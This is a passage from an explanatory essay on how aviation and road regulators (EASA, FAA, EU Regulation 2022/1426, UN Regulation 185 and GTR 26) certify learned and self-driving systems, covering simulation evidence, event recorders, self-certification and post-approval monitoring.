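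| Agent and surroundings stay as tested | The table is fixed, and changes go through a standard | The maker may update the network often, and people adapt to it |

ACAS X also leaves the flying to a pilot, who can disregard plainly wrong advice but may fail to follow correct advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. Simulations of such systems therefore need to model pilots who respond late, weakly or not at all.

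### EASA and the FAA on learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies machine learning applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems make decisions and act with little or no human involvement. EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications, but these do not cover Level 3 either, so neither document applies to an aircraft that makes its own decisions as a robotaxi does.

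EASA's guidance treats explanations for users separately from explanations for engineers and auditors. For pilots and other users, the applicant has to decide which outputs need an explanation, how much detail suits the user's expertise and the situation, and when to give the explanation, which depends partly on how urgent the decision is. A system that suggests a diversion airport could show its reasons on a screen, but a pilot who hears the collision-avoidance alert "Climb, climb" has no time to read them.

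This does not solve the certifier's problem, because an applicant with an opaque network may be able to show a pilot the right amount of detail at the right moment and still have no accurate account of how the network reached its output.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing certification methods. Both agencies are relying on industry for much of the detail, mainly through the unfinished ED-324.

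### What European road law asks of simulation

Road authorities have gone further than aviation authorities in writing rules for systems that act alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no more risk than manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations.

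A footnote gives an indicative overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a maker may use another measure if it can justify it. Supporting the target figure at 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and the 1,000 fast simulators from the earlier examples would need about four months.

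For some encounters, the regulation draws an explicit line between collisions that the vehicle must prevent and those it may not be able to. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid it whenever the time to collision at that moment exceeds

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2.

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* the maximum braking, *ρ* the delay before braking starts and *τ* the time it takes to reach full force. The values for ordinary cars are 6 metres per second squared for *β*, 0.1 seconds for *ρ* and 0.3 seconds for *τ*, so a car closing at 50 kilometres an hour must avoid a collision if it has more than 1.41 seconds to do so. The rule applies whatever the weather, but on the wet road in the earlier example, where the taxi could brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it would need 1.64 seconds. The taxi's maker would have to exclude such roads or find some other way to comply.

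The child between the vans falls under a weaker rule. At speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. The robotaxi could therefore meet this requirement and still hit the child at 30 kilometres an hour. A separate provision requires it to anticipate danger from hidden pedestrians, for instance by slowing down beside the vans, but sets no numerical requirement.

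Simulation can support the approval, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they apply to the vehicle's operational design domain. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane, including with other objects present, such as a ball or a shopping bag. Another test checks that the vehicle does not brake sharply for something it could safely drive over, such as a small branch. These two tests cover both mistakes the taxi could make in the opening example.

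So few tests cannot establish a low failure rate. They are more useful for checking the maker's claims, because if a vehicle passes a million simulated tests and then fails an easy one on a track, there is reason to doubt the simulator.

Makers also have to show that their simulators are credible. The European Commission lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it matches real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its domain. Makers must keep every simulator version that produced certification data, justify the difference they tolerate between simulated and real results, and be able to repeat a random run exactly. Being able to repeat runs would help engineers investigate the flaky tests discussed earlier.

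A requirement that is much harder to meet is that the maker's validation scenarios must be enough to show that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in scenarios that nobody validated. For rare failures, this takes a further assumption about the simulator's errors, as the example of the 300 matching pairs showed. The regulation does not specify which assumption an authority should accept.

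The authority also audits the maker's safety management system, its procedures for finding, recording and correcting safety problems. A certificate for the system lasts up to three years, and a maker that loses it can also lose its vehicle approval. An audit helps with faults that a careful organisation would catch, like Waymo's school-bus release, but it doesn't estimate how often the taxi fails.

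### From Europe to the United Nations

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two closely related sets of rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider range of legal systems, including those in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) still described it as a draft in a notice of 30 July, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation will count as adopted six months after the notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

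Both texts centre on a safety case. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), the maker has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This sounds stricter than the European comparison with ordinary crash statistics, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody publishes a separate death rate for competent and careful drivers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the global regulation sets no numerical performance requirements.

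Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority therefore has to exercise more judgement.

Regulation 185 requires the maker to explain how it selects scenarios and to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judges coverage of the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether the simulated, track and real-world results together cover enough to support the safety case. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs.

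The paragraphs Foretellix quotes from the standard mean that a large number of miles is not enough by itself. They do not support its stronger claim that under the standard "miles driven is not evidence", because they include real-world testing among the three sources of evidence. But the maker proposes the measure and the target, and some measures can reach 100 per cent without including a single pedestrian, as with the motorway recordings. Much will depend on whether assessors ask what is missing from the list.

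The rules also differ on whether authorities can use simulation in their own checks. The European regulation requires the authority to carry out or witness physical tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 European Commission proposal for explaining the UN text would allow virtual tests to confirm the maker's claims, provided they stay within the simulator's capabilities. An authority that uses the maker's own simulator for these tests can catch a misreported result but not an error in the simulator itself, such as an inaccurate model of wet asphalt. An independent assessment under the new ISO/PAS 34506 scheme could reduce the risk of missing such errors.

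| Subject | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark | No more risk than comparable manually driven vehicles | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| Numerical target | Indicative: one death per 10 million hours | None |
| Simulation | Cannot replace the listed physical tests | Forms part of the evidence, with track and real-world tests |
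| Learning in the vehicle | The maker must document how it processes the data | The rules assume that there is none |
| After approval | Monitoring and reporting | Monitoring and reporting, including annual safety data |

The assumption about learning supports part of the fourth premise. Sandhu and colleagues describe it under the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but their text says only that the framework assumes driving software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its behaviour in real time. Makers can still retrain a network elsewhere and send it out as an update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities should audit how companies manage AI, partly to avoid reapproving each updated model. That would save a great deal of work, but an audit of procedures could not replace new tests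 of a retrained network.

Some details remain unsettled. In September, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The drafting group has a mandate for at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Whether the rules demand an explanation

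Neither set of rules requires a vehicle to explain each decision, but the European Commission requires the maker to explain the system's functions, control strategies and safety measures. The maker must also list every input and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. That is easy for the hand-written braking rule, but the maker of an end-to-end network could write that the front camera affects everything the car does. This would be true but nearly useless, and the regulation does not specify how much more detail an authority should expect.

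The European recorder comes closer to explaining individual decisions. It stores listed events, such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a failure, with the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". A robotaxi that braked for a child might record "pedestrian ahead". The rules do not require the maker to show that the recorded reason caused the braking, so a plausible but false reason could satisfy them.

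The recorder also omits most of what the taxi does. If the network never detected the child, it would not have started an emergency manoeuvre, and the collision might be the only entry. The time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, twice the half-second the taxi has to decide, although the record must preserve the order of events. The recommended capacity is 2,500 time stamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. The time stamps would help an investigator find the right moment, but replaying the decision would also require the sensor data.

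One European requirement restricts the reasons behind a system's decisions by forbidding it to weigh lives by personal characteristics when harm to somebody is unavoidable. A reviewer could search hand-written code for a rule that does this, but could not do the same with a trained network, which might treat people differently without anyone having intended it. Testers could stage the same emergency with people of different ages or in wheelchairs and compare the results, but this would only cover the characteristics they thought to test.

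In October 2026, Japan presented the UN drafting group with a paper on end-to-end driving that listed three concerns: limited insight into how the system decides, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. The current rules were therefore finished before the group had settled how they should apply to end-to-end systems, whose decisions are the hardest to explain.

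### Binding approval and self-certification

In the EU, Japan and South Korea, a maker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a vehicle. Under Regulation 185, other participating countries will generally accept that approval without repeating the assessment. This spares makers a lot of duplicated testing, but one authority's mistake about a safety case can then affect many countries.

The United States helped draft the global regulation, but its adoption did not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating some or all of the text, and to notify the UN forum if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into binding rules, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective,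 and "free from unreasonable risk" does not meet either requirement.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026, due to run for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and advanced testing methods. NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident-reporting requirement for companies, in a version it says is less burdensome and focuses on safety-critical information. The federal government therefore learns about a driverless car mainly after it is on the road, although states can require their own permits.

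Canadian makers also certify their own vehicles. Transport Canada consulted on the draft global regulation in spring 2026, and Sandhu and colleagues expect the department to adopt new or amended safety standards based on it. The regulation is not enforceable in Canada until those standards are adopted. Provinces and territories will still decide matters such as licensing, insurance and liability.

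The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services before then.

In October 2026, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency also presented a paper on approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into. This would suit a company that sells the same software to several car makers. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper warns that separate approval could leave legal responsibility unclear and tempt suppliers to withhold information. Evidence from one car would not automatically apply to another, since the same network may behave differently with other brakes or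 a higher camera.

China supported the UN texts but is writing more detailed rules of its own. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that the national regulation builds on the draft global one and adds provisions suited to the Chinese system, according to GlobalAutoRegs's copy of the session report. In December 2025, China's industry ministry issued its first permits for two car models that can drive themselves under limited conditions, with a driver ready to take over.

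### Moving unresolved risk onto the road

Approval under any of these systems leaves much unknown. Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues that the European regulation never resolves this uncertainty before approval. Some of it arises when a vehicle interacts with open surroundings, a fourth form of opacity that Eriksson added to Burrell's three.

According to Eriksson, the regulation responds in three ways. It confines vehicles to an operational design domain, tests the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its parts, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. The third removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and putting it into service. Eriksson concludes that the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

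The European Commission wants vehicles monitored after approval because sensors wear out, new traffic scenarios appear, and the assumptions makers used in their tests need to be confirmed with data from the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the reports required by the UN rules as a "regulatory feedback loop". Makers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

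Eriksson is right that the risk is unresolved, but a stricter approval test could not have resolved all of it, because nobody can complete 30 million hours of real driving before any is allowed. The practical questions are how much harm could occur before monitoring reveals a mistake, and who would bear it.

Under the EU's small-series scheme, makers may register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. If each drives ten hours a day, together they drive about 5.5 million hours a year. If they met the indicative target, they would kill someone about once every two years. If the true rate were ten times higher, they would kill five or six people a year. Three deaths in the first year would be strong evidence of a problem, since a fleet that met the target would have less than a 2 per cent chance of causing three or more. The more dangerous fleet would take between six and seven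 months, on average, to cause three deaths.

Earlier warning signs could shorten that time. In an October 2026 paper, the European Commission tested possible indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.83. These indicators would help with a taxi that follows too closely, but may give no warning about one that drives faultlessly until it meets a child in a wheelchair.

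The cap on vehicle numbers also limits the harm, though a maker can add another 1,500 vehicles each year. The EU has begun to lift the cap where the risk is smallest. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. These cars must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path. The authority tests them with the smallest road user the maker says they are meant to detect, placed behind curves, on ramps and in the middle of a parking space.
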